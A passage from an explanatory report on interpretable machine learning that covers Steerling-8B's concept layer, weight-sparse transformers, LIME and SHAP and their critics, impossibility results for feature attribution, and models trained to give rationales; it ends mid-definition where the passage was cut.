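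### Steerling-8B's concept layer

The largest test of a concept layer in a language model is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the start-up Guide Labs released in February 2026. The paper by Madsen and colleagues followed in August. The model is a diffusion language model, so it fills in hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) in blocks of 64, in any order within the block, instead of writing strictly from left to right.

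No list of concepts existed for text on this scale, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas. It tagged millions of documents, merged the tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained a separate model to label about 11 billion passages. In a blind test on a sample of concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words typical of each concept. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts.

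The labels record that a concept appears somewhere in a passage but not where. Steerling therefore gives each token its own probability for a concept, and the concept loss uses the chance that at least one token expresses it:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 have a combined probability of 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 64%, and training compares that figure with the label.

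The concept layer sits just before the model's output. In an ordinary language model, the network ends with a list of numbers h for each position, and a linear last layer turns h into a score for every token that could go there. Steerling splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum over named concepts. Each has a learned list of numbers of its own, which the model multiplies by how strongly the concept is active. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model develops by itself, and ε is the residual. Because the last layer is linear, the score for a token y splits the same way:

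score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the last layer's weights for that token. The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. A legal concept might add 1.2 to the score for "plaintiff", for example. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token.

Madsen and colleagues stress that this breakdown is exact, but that is because they define ε as whatever is left of h after subtracting k and u. When the model is in use, the last layer receives the same numbers as it would without the split. Any other way of dividing h would also add up to h exactly. The division is informative only because of how Guide Labs trained the model. Training randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model cannot rely on it, fits the unnamed concepts to what the named ones miss, and penalises overlap between the two groups.

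Guide Labs also took steps against leakage. At the start of training, the last layer always received the true concept labels instead of the model's own scores. The share of true labels fell to half during pretraining, the first and longest stage. In a smaller trial, letting the share fall to zero during pretraining did not hurt capability, but it lowered a rating of how well each concept's name matches the tokens it promotes from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. The company later phased out the true labels because a model in use has none, and the rating held steady at about 3.8. That is somewhat reassuring, but the rating covers only which tokens a concept promotes, so it would not detect extra information hidden in how active the concept is.

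Steering is the counterpart of the birdwatcher's correction. A user adds a concept's numbers to the network's internal state while it writes. This worked poorly at first. Roughly a third of concepts never switched on at any steering strength, and Madsen and colleagues link this failure to the rarer concepts. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2. Steered text averaged 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt gave 0.91 and 1.59. Extra training raised the steering scores to 1.25 and 1.06, but quality remained well below that of the prompted text.

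### How much of a prediction passes through named concepts

Guide Labs reports a figure called concept contribution:

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) ÷ (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The share of each prediction that passed through concepts, named or unnamed, averaged 87.6% before the model learned to follow instructions and 89.3% afterwards. A model that sent almost everything through unnamed concepts could score just as well, so this share doesn't measure how much of a prediction people can understand.

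The formula also uses absolute values. Suppose the named concepts add 3 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 2.5 and the residual adds 0.5. Concept contribution is then 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 1.

People can name the unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes labelling a concept when the tokens it promotes most share a theme. Some themes are easy to recognise, such as British spellings or the word "you" in six languages. But a label chosen this way is a post-hoc explanation, and these concepts score lower on the company's own measure of coherence, at roughly 0.20 to 0.30 against 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones.

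The developer designed all of these measures, and some are its training losses applied to new text. That is a sensible way to check that training worked, but it is weaker evidence that people can understand the model. The results are also mixed. The measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts almost doubled during instruction training, from 1.55 to 2.86.

In an outside test, Barbiero and colleagues left out the unnamed concepts and measured how many named ones were needed to account for how the output responds to small changes in the input. About 500, or 1.5% of the library, were nearly enough. This suggests that the named concepts contribute meaningfully to the computation. The test doesn't measure their share in normal use, because it excluded the unnamed concepts, which are the main alternative to them. And 500 concepts are still far too many for a person to read for each token.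 When the researchers kept only the 16 most active concepts, the model's predictions got worse.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained many small models over a thousandfold range of computing power. Some generated text from left to right and others used diffusion, and both kinds were trained with and without the layer. For left-to-right models, ten times more computing cut the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the cuts were about 11% and 15%.

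These rates overstate how quickly concept models improve with scale, because the concept layer handicaps the smallest models most. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that concept models would eventually overtake opaque ones, as the rates imply if taken literally. They describe the penalty as a small, fixed offset. Their experiments support the claim that it didn't grow over the range they tested, but don't provide a single figure that a developer could plan around.

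The residual is a large part of why adding the layer reduces performance so little. In a trial with a model of about 1 billion parameters, removing the residual raised the loss throughout training and cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, from about 36% to 31%. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier post by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, which described the layer without a residual but reported that the learning curves with and without the layer almost overlapped.

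Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This differs from training a model without the residual, which makes it learn less. A model trained with the residual may perform nearly as well on those benchmarks after it is removed.

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which other developers released between 2023 and early 2025 and trained with 2 to 16 times more computing. The table gives average scores in percent. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks, so scores can't be compared across them.

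| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | After instruction training, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The paper says Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers on average. This is roughly right for the base models, where the peers average 57.8, but Steerling trails the best of them by almost 16 points. After instruction training, the peers average 45.4 and Steerling is about 12 points, or 26%, behind.

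It's hard to say how much of this gap is due to transparency. Steerling was trained with less computing power, and Guide Labs also made ordinary training mistakes, such as using too little mathematics and code and hiding too much of the text in the later part of pretraining. A fair test would compare Steerling with an opaque model of the same size, trained on the same data in the same way.

### Four concept designs on the same data

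Barbiero and colleagues made that kind of controlled comparison on a much smaller scale. They trained an opaque language model and four concept models on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. All five used the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better. They also measured how much the next token's probabilities changed when they edited a concept.

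| Design | Perplexity | Effect of editing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | More than 10 times the opaque model's | Largest |
| Unconstrained residual | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | About a third of the strict bottleneck's |
| Steerling-like layer | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | Smallest |
| Isolated residual | Lowest of the four | About two thirds of the strict bottleneck's |

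The Steerling-like result in the last column is not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers edited that model in its early layers and edited the others directly at the concept scores. The two plain residual designs can be compared more directly. Isolating the residual improved predictions and gave the concepts about twice as much influence, so a good design can improve both.

The paper goes further and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". Its abstract says that the concept models match opaque ones, but the results section says only that a residual closes most of the gap. More seriously, when the researchers switched off the isolated residual, perplexity returned to about the level of the strict bottleneck. Most of the model's fluency therefore came from the part that the concepts do not explain. The trade-off remains, but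 as a larger unexplained share instead of worse predictions. A library much bigger than 623 concepts might shrink that share.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Adding a concept layer does not make the network beneath it easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to understand by limiting each unit to a few connections. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and one unit may take part in many unrelated jobs. A network with only a few connections per unit is less able to spread one concept over many units.

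After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. A circuit is the smallest set of units that can still do the task. To find it, a program removes as many units as it can, by freezing each one at its average value, while keeping the error below a target. At the same overall loss, circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense ones. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

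The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this average would shrink as the text got longer, making a long nested list look like a flat one. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict an error before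 they saw it.

With the total number of weights fixed, however, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same both shrinks circuits and improves predictions, because each unit has fewer connections and training can put them in more places. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

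They also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work, even though they had picked the tasks because they seemed simple. The circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string was only partly clear.

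### Can people interpret single weights?

A circuit describes what some weights do in one task, but those weights may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested single weights on ordinary text. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

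A good rule should cover the places where the weight matters and leave out the rest. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.009, 10% of the effect lies outside the rule. The rule's score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), which is 80%. To pass, a rule must score at least 75% and apply to no more than half of the text.

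The strictest test required a rule to hold up across ten samples of new text. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model, 1.5% in that second model's dense counterpart, and 0.4% in a small conventional language model. Sparsity makes a big difference, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. The test also sets a modest standard, because a rule only has to describe when a weight matters, not what it does.

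### What kind of explanation each design guarantees

A strict concept bottleneck guarantees that the input can affect the output only through the listed concept scores. If the second step is linear or otherwise readable, a person can work out exactly how those scores produced the output. This doesn't guarantee that each score measures the concept it is named after, so an auditor still has to check for leakage and bad labels. With a residual, the concept scores explain only part of the output. Each concept's contribution is exact, and the size of the remainder is known, but the remainder is unexplained. In Steerling-8B, the contributions of the unnamed concepts are also exact, but a person has to guess what those concepts mean.

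Weight sparsity guarantees only that each unit has few connections. Researchers must still find the circuits, work out what the units represent and test their explanation, much as they would with an opaque network. But they have far less to explain, and their explanation can extend all the way from input to output.

A concept layer makes only part of a model readable. Steerling-8B has 32 ordinary transformer layers beneath its concept layer, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. To connect an output to the prompt, they gradually replace the numbers that represent each word with those of a blank and add up how sensitive the output is at each step. To connect it to the training data, they search for similar passages, which they say does not show that those passages caused the output.

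A lender's model with a concept layer might show a rejected applicant that "unstable income" lowered her score by 1.5. This would be true and useful, but it would explain only the last step, where the model computes the score from the concepts. If she has held the same job for six years, she needs to know what in her application led the network to classify her income as unstable so that she can contest the decision.

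## Explaining an opaque model after it has been trained

A lender that already uses an opaque network may not want to rebuild it with a concept layer. It can instead use a post-hoc method to explain the existing network. Two of the most popular, LIME and SHAP, work with almost any model because they only require running it on inputs and recording the outputs. For each decision, they produce a feature attribution, which gives every input feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the output.

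### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a simple imitation of the opaque model that only has to work near one case. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes the procedure, which for a loan application goes as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the application, with a different salary, debt or credit score.
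2. Run the opaque model on each copy.
3. Fit a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies that are most like the original.

The third step chooses the numbers β that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ × [f(zᵢ) − (β₀ + β₁zᵢ₁ + … + βₚzᵢₚ)]²

Here f(zᵢ) is the opaque model's output for copy i, zᵢ₁ to zᵢₚ are that copy's inputs, and wᵢ is its weight. The slopes β₁ to βₚ are the explanation. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, applied the method to a classifier that told wolves from huskies and found that the classifier relied on snow in the background. This is useful to know because the classifier would fail on a husky in the snow.

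SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in a set S keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from a baseline, usually the training data. Adding input j to the set changes the average by v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). The size of this change depends on which inputs are already in the set, so SHAP averages it over every order in which someone could add them:

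φⱼ = Σ over sets S without j of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! ÷ p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here p is the number of inputs, and the first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. φⱼ is the Shapley value of input j. For any one case, the Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. With 23 inputs, as in the FICO data, the sum for each input runs over about 4.2 million sets, so software often estimates it from a sample.

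### Two inputs that matter only together

Suppose a model has two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other. The model outputs 1 exactly when they differ. For the case (1, 0) the output is 1, and the averages are:

- v(neither input) = 0.5
- v(first input only) = 0.5, because the second is equally likely to match it or not
- v(second input only) = 0.5, for the same reason
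- v(both inputs) = 1

The first input adds nothing if it comes first in the order and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The second input's value is also 0.25, and the two values add up to the difference between 1 and 0.5.

For the case (0, 0), the output is 0 and each input gets −0.25. A second input of 0 therefore gets +0.25 when the first input is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0, which averages to zero, as does every other value of either input. Adding up these average effects gives a prediction of 0.5 for every case and recovers nothing of the model. Yet a two-level decision tree represents the rule exactly: if the first input is 1, the output is 1 only when the second is 0; otherwise, the output is 1 only when the second is 1.

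The slopes LIME fits depend on how the cases are weighted. If all four cases count equally, both slopes are zero. If the original case (1, 0) has a weight of 1, each case with one change has 0.25 and the case with two changes has 0.0625, the slopes are 0.6 and −0.6. Their signs are correct for a single change, because changing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0. But when both inputs change, LIME's linear model gives −0.28, while the true output is 1.

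### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong has reason to distrust both the explanation and the model.

The two-level tree fits her argument, since it is exact and could replace the model. But the argument works less well against explanations that aren't meant to cover the whole model. LIME's linear model might match the network's output on every altered copy of one application, but it still couldn't replace the network, because the next applicant would need a new linear model. A local explanation like this can be correct for the case it describes, but someone may apply it to cases that are too different.

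Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still use the wrong inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the re-arrest scores from COMPAS. Its model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A rule that uses race could then predict the scores quite well without describing how COMPAS computes them. She would call such rules "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

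An explanation can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of the parts of a photograph that mattered to an image network, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they give no reason to prefer either label.

### Fleisher's reply from idealized models in science

Fleisher, a philosopher, breaks this kind of objection into three premises: explanation models compute something different from the original model, they don't always predict its outputs correctly, and a model with both flaws probably doesn't give much understanding. He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from such models.

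His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. No such molecules exist, but the law is roughly accurate under many conditions, and a student who learns it understands something new about gases. Scientists call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealization.

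Fleisher thinks LIME's falsehoods are useful in the same ways. A linear model is simple enough to follow. LIME sets minor influences to exactly zero, which shows that the reader can ignore them, much as the gas law does with the forces between molecules. It also isolates the pattern the reader cares about by covering only small changes to an application, which an applicant is more likely to manage than large ones. Biologists who study food-sharing among vampire bats similarly assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so that they can concentrate on the benefit of returning favours.

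This is a good answer to the claim that any inaccuracy rules out understanding. But physicists know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate, and they have a more accurate equation for those conditions. A loan officer with a LIME report usually doesn't know where it is inaccurate or what to use instead. Fleisher accepts that a simple false model is easy to make, and that things like successful prediction justify trusting one. He also concedes that current methods may often fall short, partly because they give conflicting explanations.

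Fleisher's account doesn't support the race explanation of COMPAS either. He holds that an explanation has to give causal information, meaning how the output would change if someone changed one input and left the others alone. If COMPAS ignores race, changing a person's race would not change the score. He and Rudin could therefore agree about that case. They disagree about whether post-hoc methods are worth pursuing at all, and the answer depends a good deal on how well the explanations these methods produce perform in tests.

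### Rebuilding a model's predictions from an explanation

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) presents such a test. Its premise is that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. The paper compares LIME and SHAP with two methods that draw one curve per input. A partial dependence curve shows what the model's average output would be if every case had a given value of that input while its other inputs stayed the same. An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve adds up the effects of small changes in the input, each measured among cases that already have similar values of it.

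LIME and SHAP explain single cases, so the researchers turned their attributions into curves. They sorted cases into 20 groups by the value of an input and averaged the attributions in each group. (LIME's slopes first had to become contributions, which meant multiplying each slope by the input's distance from its average.) For a new case, they read one number off each curve and added the numbers up:

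rebuilt prediction = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

Adding up a case's own Shapley values would not have been a useful test, because they always give the right total. Invented numbers with the same total would have passed too.

The study used 13 real datasets, 9 artificial ones and four kinds of opaque model, including neural networks and random forests. The table gives the average R² on the real datasets. R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the rebuilt predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

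| Method | R², curves as they are | R², each curve rescaled to fit | R², curve values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

The last column confirms that the score depends on the explanation's content for each value of an input. LIME gained the most from rescaling because its fitting procedure shrinks the slopes, which left much of the right information on the wrong scale.

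SHAP's lead depends on relationships between the inputs. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when inputs are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model. On all five artificial datasets with independent inputs, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where inputs are related, SHAP did better on 12 of 13, with an average lead of 0.096. Partial dependence has trouble with related inputs because it evaluates the model on cases that hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

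Even the best additive summary can fit a model poorly. In the two-input example, the inputs are independent, so the proof applies, but the best additive summary is the constant 0.5, which has an R² of zero.

### Whether to keep the opaque model and explain it

Selbæk and Hammer also scored every method against the true outcomes on the yes-or-no tasks. The opaque models had an average AUROC of 0.917. An additive model fitted directly to the data reached 0.900, and the predictions rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895. Partial dependence scored 0.890, an ordinary linear model 0.883, ALE 0.870 and LIME 0.845.

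They take this as evidence against Rudin's advice to use a transparent model. They think a lender that keeps the opaque model and explains it gets the extra accuracy and loses little of what the additive model would have shown. The opaque model was more accurate on these datasets, but only by 0.017. The additive model also had no pair terms, and pair terms made a large difference on some of the datasets in Koike's comparison, so a better transparent model might close some of the gap.

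A more serious problem with their reading is that an additive explanation leaves out the part of the opaque model that justifies keeping it. They say themselves that the opaque models' remaining advantage comes from interactions between inputs, which no additive explanation can express. The explanation is therefore likely to be least reliable for applicants whom the opaque model and an additive model would treat differently, and these are the people affected by the choice between the two.

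A similar AUROC also doesn't mean that the explanation matches the model case by case. Even SHAP's curves left about a fifth of the variation in the opaque models' outputs unexplained, while an additive model's curves are its entire calculation. Selbæk and Hammer argue that the loss from related inputs can be measured and is only 1% to 2% of R² at typical correlations, but that figure comes from artificial data with a correlation of 0.3. On their real datasets, rescaling the partial dependence curves raised R² from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. They also dropped one real dataset on which partial dependence failed so badly with one model that it dominated the averages.

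The study supports keeping the opaque model when a small gain in accuracy matters and people mainly want the general trends. It offers weaker support for keeping it when each applicant needs the actual reason for a refusal, because the additive model gives that reason exactly and is almost as accurate.

Selbæk and Hammer also tested common measures of explanation quality. They damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling values, then checked whether each measure rated the intact version higher. Faithfulness correlation, which changes inputs and checks whether the output changes as the attributions predict, did so 98% of the time, and their own measure 97%. Two measures that reward explanations for having only a few important inputs rated the damaged version higher about two times in three. Listing only a few reasons therefore makes an explanation easy to read but is not evidence that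 it is faithful.

### What attributions cannot reveal about changing an input

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what would happen if she changed something. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods cannot reliably answer this. The proof covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness. The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
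- Linearity. If the model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients moves step by step from a baseline input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is at each step.

Suppose two models use income as their only input. Both give an applicant who earns $4,000 a month a 60% chance of approval, and both average 40% across the baseline distribution. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference, so income gets +0.2 in both models. But around $4,000, the chance of approval rises with income in one model and falls in the other, so the attribution doesn't show whether earning more would help the applicant.

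The general proof extends this idea. It keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and bends the model elsewhere until the attribution takes any value one likes. Now suppose someone uses the attribution to test for some behaviour near the applicant, such as a falling output. Sensitivity is the test's chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

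specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than flipping a coin. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, as neural networks are, and a baseline that includes cases some distance from the applicant.

This result concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such awkward models. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used explanation methods to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the gradient (the slope of the model at the exact case) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

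SHAP came first in Selbæk and Hammer's test but did little better than guessing in this one. The results are compatible because a Shapley value compares the applicant with an average case. This comparison helps to rebuild predictions across many people, but it doesn't show which way the output will move if the applicant's details change.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking the model directly, by changing the input and looking at the output. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in an input. To find out whether it ever moves by ε or more within a range δ, a user can try n random values in that range. The chance of detecting a real effect is

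1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect it 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten inputs, the researchers estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect it over 90% of the time. Running that many queries is practical for a lender with its own model, but not for an applicant who sees only a letter.

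*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores with measured effects inside language models. It applied SHAP to patterns of activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had picked out. Most of the links between the scores and the measured effects disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. SHAP could often locate a signal of positive or negative feeling that the researchers had inserted, with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted such a signal, its AUROC was 0.520 and 0.509, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

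### When explanation methods disagree

Different explanation methods often produce different explanations for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 had often run into such disagreements. One participant described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and weighed against it according to another.

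The researchers then measured disagreement in six ways. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of their top k inputs that two methods have in common. If one method lists debt, income and age, and another lists income, debt and postcode, their feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement also requires the inputs to be in the same positions, so here it is zero. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The methods tended to disagree more on neural networks than on logistic regression. But on photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their top regions.

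Practitioners had no good way to choose between the methods. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as always trusting a favourite method, or said they had no solution.

Attribution methods can disagree even when each result is correct by its own definition. In the two-input example, the average effects are 0, the Shapley values are 0.25, and LIME's slopes are 0 or 0.6 in size, depending on the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that people should report them along with the result.

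Interactions and correlations between inputs cause much of the disagreement between explanation methods. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) shows a prediction for which LIME scored an input at −0.16 and SHAP scored it at +0.41, and argues that the methods would give similar results on an additive model, which has no interactions. To see the effect of correlation, suppose a model scores applicants using debt but not postcode, and the two are correlated. The usual form of SHAP gives postcode no credit. A conditional form, which fills in missing inputs from people who resemble the applicant, gives it some credit because postcode helps predict debt.

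*GRANITE* (2026) addresses both causes by dividing the cases into regions where interactions and correlations matter less, and explaining each region separately. In the two-input example, one region could contain the cases where the first input is 1. The output in that region is 1 minus the second input, and for the case (1, 0) SHAP, LIME and the average effect all give the second input a contribution of 0.5. The two-level tree starts with the same split, so the explanation improves by becoming more like a transparent model. A network with many interactions might need too many regions for anyone to read.

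*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This removes the awkward choice between methods, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. If they share a flaw, their agreement may only make the error harder to notice.

Retraining can also change an explanation even when the explanation method stays the same. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and rank every input without ties. For example, suppose one lending model relies more on income than on debt, and an equally good model does the opposite. If the lender switches between them, the ranking must change, misdescribe one of the models, or leave income and debt tied. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the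 77 public datasets they surveyed.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order of the inputs is unclear. This suits an analyst who wants to know which inputs tend to matter for a given kind of model, but not a rejected loan applicant, because the lender used one particular model to refuse her and the average may not describe it.

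## Training a model to give a rationale with its answer

LIME and SHAP explain a model after it has been trained. Developers can instead train a model to give a rationale with every answer. In some designs, the model selects a few words from the input and must answer using only those words. In others, it writes an explanation in its own words.

### A generator and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model from two networks. The generator selects words from the full text, and the predictor gives an answer based only on those words. Their main test used beer reviews, in which people rate a beer's look, smell and palate (its feel in the mouth) from 0 to 5 stars. To predict the rating for look, the model should select a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and ignore the rest of the review.

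Nobody tells the model which words are the right ones. The two networks train together on the reviews and their ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and minimise

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

zₜ is 1 if the generator selects word t and 0 if it doesn't. Σ zₜ is the number of selected words, and Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁| is the number of times the review switches between selected and unselected words, which is high when the selection is scattered. Suppose λ₁ is 0.0003 and λ₂ is 0.0006, which are typical of the values Lei and colleagues used. Six words in a row from the middle of a review add 6 × 0.0003 for length and 2 × 0.0006 for switches, or 0.003 in total. Six separate words add 0.009 because they cause 12 switches. That difference is large enough to matter, since a network that read whole reviews had an average squared error of about 0.009.

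A review of average length has 145 words and therefore about 4 × 10⁴³ possible selections. Training can't try them all, so it samples a few and makes the ones with a low cost more likely.

The model predicted ratings almost as well from a small share of the words as a network did from the full review. When it selected 14% of the words to predict the rating for look, 96% of those words came from sentences about look. The figures for smell and palate were 95% and 80%. A network with attention reached 81% for look, 88% for smell and 65% for palate. However, these results depended on training the model on a subset of reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less closely related. Reviewers who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others, so a model could otherwise predict the rating for look from praise of the smell.

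### Making the design easier to train

The generator learns which words matter from the predictor's errors, but the predictor learns only from the words the generator selects. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) call this a "chicken and egg" problem and find that it is worse for small networks.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) splits training into separate stages. A network trained on the full text first scores the words, for example by how much attention it gives them. The top-scoring words become the rationale, and a new predictor is trained on those words alone. Attention may be a poor guide to which words the first network used, but the new predictor's answers depend only on the rationale because it sees no other text.

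Dai and Goebel keep the joint training and add a teacher. They first train a large generator and predictor as the teacher, then train a smaller pair to copy its selections and answers. For photographs, the model selects small square patches instead of words. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Share selected | Large network, full input | Large network, selection only | Small network, full input | Small network, selection only | Small network, selection only, with teacher |
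|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 10% | 91.4 | 91.2 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 15% | 98.4 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| Photographs, 20 classes | 15% | 94.7 | 83.0 | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

Giving a rationale barely lowers the large network's accuracy on film reviews, presumably because a few words usually show whether the reviewer liked the film. On the harder set of photographs, it lowers accuracy by almost 12 points. The teacher restores much of the accuracy the small network loses, and on film reviews the small network is even more accurate with a tenth of the words than it was with all of them.

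### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers judge selected rationales mainly by two measures. A rationale is sufficient if the model gives the same answer from the rationale alone. It is comprehensive if it contains all the relevant words, so that the model can't reach the answer from what is left. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define them as

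sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale only))

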